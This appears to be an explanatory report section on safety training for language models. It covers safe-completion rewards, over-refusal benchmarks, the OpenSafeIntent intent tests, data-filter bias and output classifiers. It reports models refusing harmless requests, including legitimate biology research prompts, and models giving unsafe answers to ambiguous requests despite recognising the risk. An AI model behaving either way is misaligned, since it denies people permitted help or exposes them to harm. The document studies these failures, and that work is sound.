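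Jones and colleagues use the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the risk in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assume that the test requests resemble those real users will send.

Developers can estimate how much risk remains, but they need realistic examples of a fault to correct it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing such examples for 21 combinations of a prompt and a behaviour, such as profanity, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The researchers had collected a billion ordinary answers from a small model, so they could check whether the examples resembled what the model really writes. Prompting needed little computing, but its examples remained a poor match however much computing the researchers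 used. Training a copy of the model on real examples worked better, but only after the researchers had used about as much computing as it takes to generate a million answers, much of it to find the examples. Training against examples from targeted prompts may therefore teach a model to avoid an artificial version of a fault but not the natural one.

### When the same answer can help or harm

Noticing an answer and scoring it correctly doesn't determine how it will be used, because the reward model scores the same words whatever the user's purpose. An explanation of how fraudsters choose their victims can help a bank train its staff or help a fraudster, just as a formal condolence note can comfort or threaten.

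Developers have usually handled potentially harmful requests through refusal training, which teaches the model to judge a request and either answer it fully or decline. This works for openly malicious requests, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes it as brittle when the user's purpose is unclear. The paper shows that OpenAI's o3 model refused one request but fully answered another that asked for the same information in more neutral words.

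Refusal training can also make models decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), this happens when harmless wording in the harmful training examples becomes a cue for refusing. For example, "drop" and "execute" can sound dangerous but are everyday database commands. The paper's remedy is to add harmless training requests that contain the same cues. With one Llama 2 model, this led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than adding general harmless data did, and it still improved safety.

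Current models do well on older tests of over-refusal but much worse on newer ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models refused only 0.4–2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older test, but 15.2–45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. Developers may have trained their models on the kinds of request in the older tests without solving the general problem.

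Unnecessary refusals also affect scientists. In *RefusalBench* (2026), frontier models refused 20.0% of biology prompts written as legitimate research requests, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. A model that judged risk well would refuse the borderline prompts more often, so these refusals look like reactions to the subject or the wording.

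### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan and colleagues propose judging the answer instead of the request, an approach they call safe completion, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores how safe the answer is, from 0 for a severe violation of the company's written policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. An answer can score well for helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. The reward is

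reward = helpfulness × safety

The table shows three possible answers to a request that could have a good or a bad purpose. The last column gives a weighted sum for comparison.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Helpfulness × safety | 0.9 × helpfulness + 0.1 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but risky | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Helpful within limits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

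Multiplying the scores ranks the limited answer well above the risky one, while adding them ranks the risky answer first. With these scores, a weighted sum also gives the right order if helpfulness has less than about 73% of the weight. The advantage of multiplying is that an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can still reward an answer that gives up too much safety for helpfulness. An answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets 0.70, which beats the limited answer. The outcome therefore depends on how much the safety model deducts for minor violations, and people disagree about what counts as a violation, as they do about what is offensive.

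The product also barely separates a bare refusal from the risky answer. With β at 0.1, the 0.02 difference between them changes their odds by only about 22%, while the 0.42 difference between the limited answer and the risky one changes the odds by a factor of 67. So the policy must be able to write limited answers before reinforcement learning starts. Yuan and colleagues first train it to imitate three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative.

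The old policy restricted requests for advice on wrongdoing. The revised policy restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, so a broad overview may be acceptable where instructions are not. The user's stated intent still counts, so the model should refuse anyone who says they want to hurt people. The new policy limits how much an answer could help the most malicious reader, though the model still doesn't know how the answer will be used. The policy also withholds details from honest users who need them.

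### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of the new reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers then compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers per comparison. They used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's policy.

Raters judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's share of answers with the lowest safety rating was also a third smaller. The main benefit was therefore greater helpfulness, with a modest gain in safety.

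An AI grader applied the policy to about 9,000 prompts and found that helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with general safety advice scores at least 2. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were mostly less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe and the new one was about half a point more helpful.

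OpenAI's released models showed larger differences. The grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biological prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may explain only part of the gap.

Plaut found less encouraging results when he trained tool-using models for safety, helpfulness or both. Across all his training methods, a gain in one usually came with a loss in the other, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals together followed the same trade-off, although the data included responses that were both safe and helpful. He used direct preference optimisation on choices between actions and didn't multiply two scores, so his results don't contradict those obtained by multiplying scores. They suggest that including both goals in the data is not enough to achieve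 both. The same problem appears when developers pool judgements of helpfulness and harm without labelling them.

### The same task with different intentions

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models adjust their help to the user's purpose. Its benchmark has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious request for help with the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous request. Because the task stays the same within a set, a change in the answer is more likely to reflect the stated purpose than the topic or difficulty.

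Twenty models were scored on utility, defined as an answer's helpfulness if it is safe and zero if it is not. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.56, and the mean for all models was 0.42. The practical maximum is below 1 because a good answer to a malicious request can't be very helpful. A model that gave no help with the malicious version of each request and answered the other two versions perfectly would score 0.67.

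The results for ambiguous requests cast doubt on a central idea of safe completion:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Leaving out operational details did not reliably make answers safe. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a general answer can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. But models may have given general answers mostly to the riskiest requests, which would make them seem less safe than they are. A fairer test would compare different types of answer to the same request.

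The wording of a prompt also affected whether the answer was safe. Of the sets of ambiguous paraphrases, 25% got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, while 53% got only safe answers and 21% got only unsafe ones. Some of the mixed results may come from randomness in how the models choose words, since the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next.

Uppaal and colleagues then took the prompts that had led to unsafe answers and asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models usually chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to recognise the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had answered the same prompts unsafely. Better training in recognising risk would help models that miss the risk more than models that recognise it but still answer unsafely.

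All these figures depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the answers. Its ratings of harm on ambiguous requests differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while people differed from one another by 0.56. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than small differences between models.

### Measures outside the reward

Feedback makes a harmful answer less likely but may not remove the knowledge behind it. Developers therefore also filter the text used in a model's initial training, since a model is less likely to produce dangerous details that were absent from that text. But filters can miss the same problems that raters miss. Hofmann and colleagues argue that filters remove openly racist text but let through subtler material, such as parodies of African American English. Haq and Saldías cite research finding that filters for quality and toxicity also discard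 African American English disproportionately, and that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some large datasets. A model trained on such data would have few ordinary examples of the dialect to offset the parodies.

Written policies help with cases no rater has judged, and they give raters, reward models and the model being trained the same standard. Yet a model that has learned a rule can still break it, as GPT-5.4 did on the ambiguous requests.

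In addition to safety training, developers run separate classifiers that check requests and answers while people use the model. A classifier can stop a harmful answer that never appeared in training. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests and a classifier catches 99% of these, one harmful answer gets through per 100 million requests. The true rate would be higher if the classifier tends to miss the same unusual cases as the safety training, which is likely if both used similar examples.

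Classifiers also cause over-refusal. A classifier that wrongly blocked 0.1% of a billion harmless requests a day would block a million. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the same measurements, the model itself refused another 6.2%. A better training reward could have prevented only the model's own refusals, which were about a quarter of the total.

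A classifier that checks one answer at a time would not catch covert prejudice either, because there is nothing wrong with suggesting that someone become a cook. To find it, a developer has to send the same request in two dialects and compare the answers.
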